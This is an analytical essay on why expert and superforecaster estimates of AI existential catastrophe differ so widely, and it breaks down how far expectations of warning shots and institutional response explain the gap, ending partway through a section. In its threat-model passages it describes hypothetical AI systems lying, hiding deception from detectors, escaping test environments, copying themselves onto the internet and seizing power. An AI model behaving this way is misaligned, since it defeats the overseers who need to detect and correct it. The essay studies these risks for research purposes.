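# Expected warning shots and institutional response as explanations of the gap in AI catastrophe estimates

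## The gap in risk estimates and the two expectations said to explain it

Informed people disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some put the probability this century below one in a thousand, while others put it at one in four. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his own figure for "doom" at 99%. Such an estimate, often called p(doom), is a personal judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. People also mean different things by "doom". Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

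One proposed explanation of the disagreement is that people who give low estimates expect dangerous AI to fail visibly and early, and governments and firms to react in time, while people who give high estimates expect few chances to correct course. If this explanation is right, much of the disagreement over AI risk is about warnings and institutions, and evidence about how institutions behave should narrow it.

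### How wide the gap is

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. For a less severe outcome, the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

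A follow-up in April and May 2023 produced a far wider gap. The institute had 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI argue with each other for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. The paper defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100.

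The figures from the two studies are not interchangeable, because the studies defined the outcome differently and recruited participants differently. If only 500,000 people survived and humanity never recovered, that would be a catastrophe under the 2023 definition but not extinction under the 2022 one. Machines ruling over billions of living and prosperous people would not count under either definition. For the 2023 study, the institute picked its skeptics from tournament participants who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1%, and it looked for concerned participants whom it expected to give estimates above 10%. The 2023 gap is therefore partly a product of selection. It shows how far apart thoughtful people can be, but it is weak evidence of how far apart they usually are. Based on these cut-offs, a low estimator is someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe this century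 at around 1% or less, and a high estimator is someone who puts it at around 10% or more. The median AI expert of 2022, at 3%, falls between the two groups.

Even among the same 22 people, the gap changes with the question. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. That is a ratio of 32, compared with more than 150 for existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why skeptics consider mass death so much more likely than the end of humanity, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that society would respond successfully to an extreme catastrophe.

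The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or in ratios. Suppose a skeptic moves from 0.1% to 1% while the other side stays at 25%. The gap shrinks by less than 4% in percentage points, but by about two fifths on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step counts equally. A claim that some factor "explains half the disagreement" therefore means little without a stated scale. Initial answers within the skeptical group also varied widely around the median, from 0.0000001% to 3%, which is a larger ratio than the ratio between the two groups' medians.

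Estimates published in 2026 also vary widely. In September, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, released answers it had collected in December 2024. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Also in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

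A smaller gap appeared in late spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people by 2100. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians as 5% for experts and 2.4% for superforecasters. The expert median was about twice the superforecaster median, compared with nearly six times on a similar question in the 2022 tournament. The institute used different experts in the two exercises, so the smaller gap may reflect who answered more than any change of mind.

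### What the explanation claims

The explanation has a source in the debate itself. At the end of the 2023 study, the institute asked each participant for the best arguments on both sides. One member of the concerned group summarized the skeptics' case as "dangers will be apparent before they reach critical levels and can be addressed then". This summary contains both expectations, one about warnings and one about how people respond to them. Because it is an opponent's paraphrase, it may not represent the skeptics' view accurately.

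Here, a warning shot is a visible AI failure that is harmful or alarming, falls short of existential catastrophe, and could prompt correction. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern. An early post, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, also used a narrower definition, an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been dismissive. A commenter objected that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for pandemics.

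Both definitions require people to react to the event. If a failure counts as a warning shot only when people take it seriously, then warning shots are effective by definition, and we can't ask how often people ignore them. The looser definition allows that question.

A usable warning is a warning shot that comes early enough, and is understood well enough, for people to act on it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that argues for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists conditions that an event must meet before it can motivate effective action. The event must happen while there is still time to act, make an impression, come suddenly, and lie outside what the audience already expected. People must blame AI for it and react to further development with hostility rather than enthusiasm. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. A pandemic started with AI help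 would be a horrifying and sudden warning shot, but quite possibly not a usable warning, because investigators might never establish that AI played a part, and governments busy with the sick could lose the time they had for regulating AI.

An institutional response is anything governments, firms or international bodies do to reduce AI danger, before or after a warning shot, such as passing a statute, halting a training run or signing a treaty. An adequate response is one that actually prevents the catastrophe, so a long list of laws and pledges does not by itself show that the response is adequate.

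The gap has other possible explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main drivers of the disagreement they studied, and the adequacy of society's response is only one. The camps also disagreed about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in all relevant domains, how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Timing seems especially important. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a steep fall in human well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. This result fits better with skeptics thinking the danger is far off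 than with skeptics trusting institutions to handle AI permanently, though the comparison is loose because the question covered more outcomes.

The institute's 2026 forecasts give the explanation some initial support. According to Insider.gr, optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would lower the risk considerably, because society would have a chance to adapt, and both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid progress. So both groups seem to think that time to react matters, but they could still disagree about how much of it there will be.

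### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A remark such as "she expects warning shots" can refer to several different probabilities:

1. the chance that AI causes a damaging event of a stated size by a stated date;
2. the chance that the danger shows before it is fatal, if someone builds dangerous AI;
3. the chance that the response is adequate, given a warning;
4. the chance that people act adequately without any warning.

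Surveys mostly ask whether damaging events will happen by a given date, because the answers can eventually be checked. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions that included how likely a smaller-scale AI harm event is and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. An answer to the harm question reflects beliefs about both how AI fails and how soon capable AI will exist.

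Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance that anyone builds AI capable of mass harm before 2030. Her probability that such an AI causes a disaster by then cannot exceed 3%, and she says 1%. Asked to imagine that a laboratory does build one in a later decade, she says 95%, because she expects clumsy early versions to fail in public first. Her answers are consistent, since the first mostly reflects when she thinks such an AI will be built. Another forecaster might give a 60% chance of serious AI damage by 2030, through fraud and sabotage, but only a 20% chance that a truly dangerous system would show signs of danger in time. A survey that asked only about damage by 2030 would wrongly suggest that the second forecaster has more confidence in warnings.

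People disagree about how likely AI's dangers are to become apparent in time. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* contains the argument that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to frighten anyone from one too capable to fail at a takeover, and that a system within that range would probably wait. A commenter replied that there would be many failures, such as AI employees embezzling, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. But the same commenter thought developers would gradually eliminate such failures until only the patient and treacherous kind remained. On this view, whether the earlier incidents count as a warning depends on how far people are willing to generalize from them.

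A warning can also come in time but prompt little action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies afterwards did surprisingly little of what they could have done to prepare for the next pandemic. Someone persuaded by that example could confidently expect warnings and still estimate a high risk of AI catastrophe.

Action without any warning is easiest to overlook because it requires no dramatic event. Governments might regulate because of arguments or laboratory tests, and firms might hold back a model that has harmed nobody. A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that some optimistic forecasts surely already include the possibility that governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. If so, someone could give a low estimate without thinking the technology would be safe if left alone, and, as another commenter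 there notes, low forecasts do not show that regulation is unnecessary. Someone with a low estimate might also place no weight on warning shots and still rely heavily on institutions.

### Explaining the gap and being right

An expectation explains part of the gap if the two camps' estimates would move closer together once they agreed about that expectation. This claim is about what people believe and how those beliefs are connected, so it could be entirely correct even if the low estimators are counting on a response that never comes. The low estimators could also turn out to be right for an unrelated reason, such as AI systems never developing dangerous goals.

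Track records so far do not settle which camp to believe. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on AI progress. For example, they gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did, while domain experts gave 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

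Researchers use conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens, to find out what a disagreement depends on. A question whose answer would change someone's risk estimate is a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned participant whose risk estimate starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%; a no would raise it to 29.7%. A question's value of information is how much its answer is expected to move one person's estimate. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to shrink the disagreement between two people, and a negative value means the disagreement is expected to widen. A question can have a high value of information but no value of discrimination, since both people may move in the same direction by similar amounts.

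These tools matter because people may settle on their estimates first and find reasons for them afterwards. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament didn't move either side much, despite incentives to share the best arguments. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views. Someone who has settled on 0.1% will find it natural to add that the authorities would step in, while someone at 25% will naturally doubt it. Both expectations would then correlate with the estimates without having caused them.

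## Estimates broken into steps

Two risk estimates are easier to compare when both are calculated by multiplying probabilities for the same steps, because the comparison then shows at which step the two people disagree. The arithmetic can also show how strong beliefs about warnings and institutions would have to be to produce a gap as wide as the one between the camps, though not what anyone actually believes.

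### A formula for the two expectations

Let D be the chance that someone builds an AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody corrected it. Let w be the chance of a usable warning in that case, and r the chance of an adequate response once the warning has come. Correction works only if both happen, so the chance of catastrophe is

P = D × (1 − w × r)

The term in brackets is the chance that correction fails. Someone who expects both warning shots and an effective institutional response will give it a low value, which reduces the estimate whatever D is.

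In this illustration, the totals are the final medians of the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%, but the values of w and r are hypothetical.

| | High estimator | Low estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (P) | 20% | 0.12% |
| Usable warning (w) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Adequate response (r) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Correction fails (1 − w × r) | 0.91 | 0.0975 |
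| D, worked back from the rows above | 22% | 1.2% |

The chances that correction fails differ about 9-fold, while the total gap is about 167-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two people's very sharp disagreement about warnings and responses therefore accounts for only 44% of the gap (log 9.3 / log 167). The other 56% comes from D, where they differ about 18-fold over other questions, such as whether anyone will build such an AI this century and whether it would have dangerous goals.

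The result is sensitive to small differences in the low estimator's confidence. If she sets both w and r at 0.9 instead of 0.95, and her total stays at 0.12%, the share falls to 31%. At 0.99, it rises to 75%. I doubt many people can tell by introspection whether they are 95% or 99% sure that governments would respond adequately, but that difference determines whether the two expectations explain less than half of the gap or most of it.

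The two expectations could explain the whole gap only if the two people agreed on D. The low estimator's w × r would then have to exceed 99%, even if the high estimator gave correction no chance. The low estimator would have to think that people would catch and stop 199 of every 200 AIs capable of ending humanity.

### Why the share depends on the scale and the order

In percentage points, the same example gives quite different answers depending on whose estimate is changed. If the high estimator adopts the low estimator's w and r, his estimate drops from 20% to 2.1%, which closes 90% of the gap. If the low estimator adopts his values, her estimate rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, which closes only 5%. Both estimates change by a factor of nine, but D is 22% for the high estimator and 1.2% for the low estimator.

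The order in which the two people settle their differences matters for the same reason. Suppose the high estimator adopts all of the low estimator's views, one step at a time. If he changes his mind about warnings and responses first, they account for 90% of the change in his estimate and D accounts for 10%. If he changes his mind about D first, D accounts for 95% and warnings and responses account for 5%. Someone could therefore truthfully report that institutions explain nearly all of the gap or almost none of it, depending on which step they change first.

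The shares below use logarithms to remove the dependence on order. On a logarithmic scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a move from 2% to 20%, although someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would care far more about the second.

If the high estimator comes to agree with the low estimator about warnings, raising w to 0.95 but keeping r at 0.3, his estimate falls only from 20% to 15.7%, because he now expects clear warnings but thinks people will mostly waste them. If he also changes his mind about r, his estimate drops to 2.1%. By contrast, losing confidence in either w or r is enough to raise the low estimator's estimate from 0.12% to about 0.9%, and losing confidence in the other as well adds only another 0.2 percentage points.

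### Action without a warning

The formula so far assumes that nobody acts adequately unless a warning comes. Let a be the chance that people do so anyway, because of arguments, laboratory tests or ordinary caution. Then

P = D × (1 − w × r − (1 − w) × a)

The same expression can be written as D × (1 − a − w × (r − a)), which shows the role of warnings more clearly. A warning lowers the risk only to the extent that people respond better with it than without it, so if r and a are equal, w has no effect on the result.

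Suppose both people in the example think a warning makes no difference to how good the response is, so a is 0.3 for the high estimator and 0.95 for the low one. Correction then fails with probability 0.7 and 0.05. Beliefs about institutions now account for 52% of the gap on the logarithmic scale and beliefs about warnings for none of it, even though one person puts the probability of a warning at 0.3 and the other at 0.95. Someone who saw this difference in w in a survey might easily attribute much of the disagreement to warnings.

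Someone who expects few warnings can also reach a low estimate. If w is 0.2 and r and a are both 0.9, correction fails 10% of the time, nearly the same as for the low estimator in the table.

A law that stops firms from ever building a catastrophic AI could count either as action without a warning or as a reason for a lower D. Either is fine if a forecaster counts the law only once. But two forecasters who expect the same law and count it in different places will seem to disagree about D when they don't. This problem will come up again with the real estimates.

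### Several chances to correct course

Some low estimators expect a long run of smaller failures rather than a single warning, with each failure giving people another chance to fix the problem. If each chance independently has a 50% probability of success, one chance leaves 50% of the original risk and seven leave 0.8%. Eight would be enough to explain the entire gap in the worked example with equal values of D. A low estimator can therefore be extremely confident that the problem will eventually be fixed while having only modest confidence in each attempt, and needn't think that governments are especially competent.

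The 0.8% figure assumes that the seven attempts are independent. If there is a 10% chance that some shared cause makes them all fail together, and they otherwise work half the time as before, the remaining risk is about 11%, and adding more chances can never bring it below 10%. After the first few chances, then, a low estimate depends mostly on how likely they are to all fail for the same reason. For example, dangerous systems might behave well whenever anyone is looking, or every response might depend on the same few governments agreeing.

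### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known attempt to break the risk into steps with actual numbers is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful task such as science or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, with 2070 as the deadline:

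1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-Impact Failures: some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
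5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the individual values. He defines existential catastrophe as a drastic loss of humanity's future potential, which is broader than extinction, so his total cannot be compared directly with the medians of the 2022 tournament or the 2023 study.

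The Disempowerment premise comes close to measuring how much correction Carlsmith expects after an enormous warning. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina by his reckoning, people would have about as strong a reason to act as they could get without permanently losing control. Carlsmith's 40% implies a 60% chance that the power-seeking stops short of complete disempowerment. He thinks the world might correct the problem at that stage, but he is far from sure.

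Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar failure. He uses the term for cases where people notice and correct unintended power-seeking in comparatively weak systems, perhaps in contained tests designed to provoke it. Such systems might lie, try to break out of their test environment or gain access to resources without permission. He gives three reasons why these warnings might not be enough.

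Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and some repairs only hide it. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems grow more capable, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will catch. Developers could mistake the decline for success. Finally, some actors may go ahead even when everyone knows the risk, because they stand to profit or fear falling behind, and this puts pressure on more careful competitors. In the formula, Carlsmith's w is fairly high and his r is much lower.

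### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy invited others to review a draft of Carlsmith's work and give their own probabilities. Most answered the same six questions, so readers can see where high and low estimators differ.

The reviewers included the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. One of the two anonymous reviewers was a software engineer on an AI research team. Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel, who both gave low estimates, explained their answers to the same questionnaire at length, each in a document titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

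Carlsmith's post *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment later collected answers from superforecasters. The superforecasters worked alone at first, then discussed the questions as a team, and made their final updates in May 2023. The last row of the table gives the medians after those updates.

| | Time-lines | Incen-tives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disem-powerment | Catas-trophe | Overall |
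|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
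| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest overall figure, above 77%, but he grouped the premises differently. He put 85% on Timelines, 95% on something like Alignment Difficulty, and 95% on existential catastrophe if both hold. That last 95% includes his pessimism about how people would respond to warnings, but its effect can't be isolated from the numbers he gave.

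The estimate from the other anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, was below 0.001%, but the reviewer may have misread the last premise and gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty.

The Disempowerment column roughly fits the proposed explanation. The two highest totals in the table go with disempowerment estimates of 95% and 80%, and the four lowest go with estimates of 30% or less. But the fit is loose in the middle. Wallace is about as pessimistic as Lifland about correction once misaligned systems are in use, giving the two failure premises 95% and 75% against Lifland's 90% and 80%. Yet Wallace's total is only 2%, largely because he gives a 10% chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070.

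### How much of the gap lies in disempowerment

The next table shows how much each of the six premises contributes to the gap between a high and a low estimator. Each share is the logarithm of the ratio between the two people's probabilities for that premise, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the products of their six probabilities. A negative share means the low estimator gave that premise the higher probability.

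| | Kokotajlo and Garfinkel | Lifland and Aschenbrenner | Lifland and superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the products | 108 | 58 | 144 |
| Timelines | 20% | 24% | −4% |
| Incentives | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 34% | 16% | 5% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13% | 8% | 26% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 16% | 17% |

Disempowerment accounts for a quarter of the gap in one pair, a third in another and somewhat more than half in the third. The worked example's 44% falls inside that range, and its hypothetical values were not far from real people's answers. Its high estimator expected correction to work 9% of the time, and its low estimator 90%. If we read Disempowerment as the chance that correction fails, Kokotajlo expects correction to work 5% of the time, Lifland 20%, Aschenbrenner 80% and the superforecasters 95%.

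The superforecasters' answers are the most favorable to the proposed explanation. Their low total comes entirely from the later premises, not from a belief that powerful AI was far off or easy to align. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, but they put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 25% and the chance that such failures would lead to complete disempowerment at 5%.

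In his review, by contrast, Garfinkel names Alignment Difficulty as his most important point of disagreement with Carlsmith and finds the discussion of correction "reasonably persuasive". He doubts that ordinary training would accidentally produce a system bent on conquest, because developers would have to reward increasingly terrible behavior along the way. He compares such a system to a pair of trousers that explodes, which someone could make by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but which no sensible way of making trousers would produce by accident. Someone with this view can be quite unsure how governments would cope with a rogue AI and still give a very low estimate, because he thinks governments will probably never face one.

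How much of the percentage-point gap the Disempowerment step explains again depends on who changes their mind. If Lifland accepted the superforecasters' 5% for this step, his estimate would fall from 30% to 1.9%, closing 94% of the gap between the two products. If the superforecasters accepted his 80%, theirs would rise from 0.2% to 3.3%, closing about a tenth of the gap.

All these answers date from 2021 to 2023, and Timelines is the premise most affected by what has happened in AI since. If each pair agreed on Timelines and changed no other answers, Disempowerment's share of the gap would rise to 31% for Kokotajlo and Garfinkel and to 45% for Lifland and Aschenbrenner, but fall to 54% for Lifland and the superforecasters. Disagreement about correction could therefore make up a larger share of a smaller gap even if no one had learned anything new about institutions.

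### Correction outside the disempowerment premise

A share of 25% to 56% is not a fair estimate of the role of the two expectations, because some forecasters also count their hopes for correction in steps other than Disempowerment. Carlsmith's first reason why High-Impact Failures might not happen is that the world would have seen warning shots by then and might have responded to them adequately. His 40% for Alignment Difficulty also reflects an expectation that testing will reveal many problems before systems are used, and that liability, regulation and public anger will make doubtful systems less attractive. Forecasters estimate Disempowerment on the assumption that these earlier attempts at correction have failed, so their answers may reflect a more pessimistic view of institutions than they hold in general.

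The anonymous engineer gives High-Impact Failures only 10%, being optimistic that warning shots and feedback from earlier mistakes would prevent failures of that size. The engineer's 90% for Disempowerment is higher than Lifland's and, read alone, would suggest deep distrust of institutions. The difference on High-Impact Failures accounts for 85% of the gap between the engineer and Lifland, while the difference on Disempowerment slightly narrows it. Expected correction therefore probably explains a good deal of their disagreement, which a comparison of Disempowerment alone would miss.

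The two premises add up to 37% for Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, 42% for Lifland and Aschenbrenner, and 82% for Lifland and the superforecasters. In a review, Nanda recommended splitting warning shots out as a separate variable, which would have made this guesswork unnecessary.

Expected correction even affects the last premise. Aschenbrenner gives only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, partly because he thinks people would fight hard against an AI with really bad objectives and would probably win. The AIs that do take over in his scenarios are therefore mostly nearly harmless ones that nobody tried hard to stop. This reasoning is about correction, although in the table his estimate looks like a judgment about values. The superforecasters' 40% on the same question may have similar reasons, or it may reflect a moral view that losing power to AI isn't so bad. Carlsmith regards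 the question as largely philosophical, which he says makes him less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

These combined shares also reflect factors that have little to do with warnings or institutions. A trillion-dollar failure might stop short of disempowerment because the AI lacks the computing power, money or skill to go further. Garfinkel found it hard to picture what the trillion-dollar failure would be. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic, ruined infrastructure or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would make people much more afraid of AI than others would. He would rather have estimated the chance of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any measurable damage, in which case there would be no warning of this kind.

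Aschenbrenner is the low estimator who comes closest to the proposed explanation. He names correction as one of his two main disagreements with Carlsmith, but he relies mostly on competition and only partly on governments. He expects rival states, companies and other AI systems to keep a misaligned AI in check, much as they now keep each other in check. He adds that governments could use navies to stop shipments of computer chips and missiles to destroy data centers, or that a particularly scary warning shot could lead to a moratorium while narrower AI systems help to find a solution. He thinks society is, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and cites the suspension of a Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

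Carlsmith's replies in Aschenbrenner's review bear on the problem of independent chances. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different AI systems would fail in a correlated way, and he expects many opportunities for warning shots. Carlsmith answers that the failures would have an obvious common cause, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He also suspects, in line with the early forum post on warning shots, that few AIs would be able to frighten the world into a moratorium but still fail to take power. And he doesn't assume that people will reverse every lesser grab for power. An AI that copies itself onto the internet and quietly makes money might become one more problem the world lives with.

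I think Carlsmith is right that a common cause is easy to name, but naming one doesn't show how likely it is. The arithmetic above suggests that this probability matters more than the number of warnings. A low estimator who expects dozens of chances but gives a shared failure a 10% probability reaches roughly the same estimate as the low estimator in the first table, who expected only one chance and thought it likely to succeed.

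### Objections to multiplying the steps

Some reviewers thought that a chain of premises gives answers that are too low, a problem critics call the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith describes three ways it could arise. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added step lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even when some premises are false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

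He answers that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits that this proves little, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using low and high guesses for each premise moved his total between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. His own estimates therefore varied more than those of many pairs of people differ.

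Lifland instead objected that asking how a catastrophe might come about makes safety look like the default. He thought it would be better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which the risk is very low. Soares similarly argued that survival requires many things to go right, so the chain of steps should lead to survival rather than catastrophe. Someone with consistent probabilities would give equivalent answers either way, but people's probabilities may not be consistent.

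The answers appear somewhat inconsistent. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. In both cases the direct estimate is higher, as the critics would predict. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the individual products even if every forecaster is consistent.

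Using Kokotajlo's direct estimate barely changes the result for him and Garfinkel, with Disempowerment's share of their gap falling from 25% to 23%. Using the superforecasters' direct answer of 1% has a larger effect. Their gap with Lifland shrinks from 144-fold to 30-fold, and the 16-fold difference on Disempowerment then equals 82% of the gap on the logarithmic scale. The six shares also no longer add up to 100%, which suggests that the superforecasters' answers to the individual questions don't fully represent the reasoning behind their overall estimate.

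## Other forecasting studies and surveys of experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group said that a series of escalating, deadly warning shots would lower its estimate of the risk. In a companion project by the institute, a similar group of experts said that a different kind of warning shot would raise theirs. Whether a warning shot would reassure people with high estimates therefore seems to depend on the kind of warning shot.

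### Administrative disempowerment

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, again meaning a world population below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each gave a probability of extinction and named events that would change it. The team turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions and screened out most of them. Eight superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then gave detailed forecasts on the remaining questions. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%. Each expert saw a random selection of the questions, so only four to six experts answered any one question.

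All eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 study, and the institute drew the experts from its list of candidates for that study. Any agreement between the two studies is therefore only weak confirmation.

The warning shot that worried the experts is called "administrative disempowerment". It counts as having happened if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of these things in some country:

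- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a substantial part of their money, or domestic account holders from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more;
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
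- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

The experts gave this a 37% chance on average. If it happened, they would multiply their estimates of extinction by an average of 1.9, raising the group's estimate from 17% to about 32%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the experts considered extinction more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it, which puts their estimate without it below 16%. He accepted that such an event would signal more dangerous AI, but thought it might also spur politicians, AI leaders and the public to act. He asked why the experts were so confident that the bad news would outweigh the good.

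The institute replied that too few experts had answered to draw strong conclusions from the number. It also suggested that this type of warning might not prompt a useful reaction, or might be particularly hard to recover from. In the 2023 study, the warning shots involved mass deaths or great damage, and the concerned participants, many of whom also took part in this study, mostly shared the reader's reasoning. The few experts who happened to get this question might also have been people who don't expect society to respond well.

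The wording of the question suggests another explanation. The expert who proposed the event described a warning shot followed by an inadequate response, such as a poor workaround or "security theater". The final question omits the response, but its time limits partly imply it. If AI systems have kept people out of their bank accounts for a year, the authorities have already failed to fix the problem quickly. The definition also doesn't require the AI to be out of control. A government that used AI to enforce a blacklist would qualify, and the institution that ought to respond would then be causing the harm.

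McCaslin and colleagues also did not limit their forecasts to causal links, so an estimate that assumes a warning shot reflects both what the event reveals about AI and how people respond to it. Suppose an expert gives a 19% chance that someone builds an AI that would be catastrophic if uncorrected, and a 90% chance that correction fails, for a total of 17%. If she assumes a warning shot, she raises the first figure to 40% because the event would be evidence that dangerous AI is more likely than she thought. She lowers the second to 80% because the event would also frighten governments into action. Her new total is 32%, the same as the experts' actual figure, even though she thinks the warning would make correction more likely to succeed.

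The superforecasters' average multiplier for the same event was 13.4, but this comes almost entirely from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven, on average, wouldn't change their estimates.

### Which camp expects more warning shots

The table gives each group's average probability for some of the study's events, and the average factor by which people would multiply their probability of extinction if each event happened.

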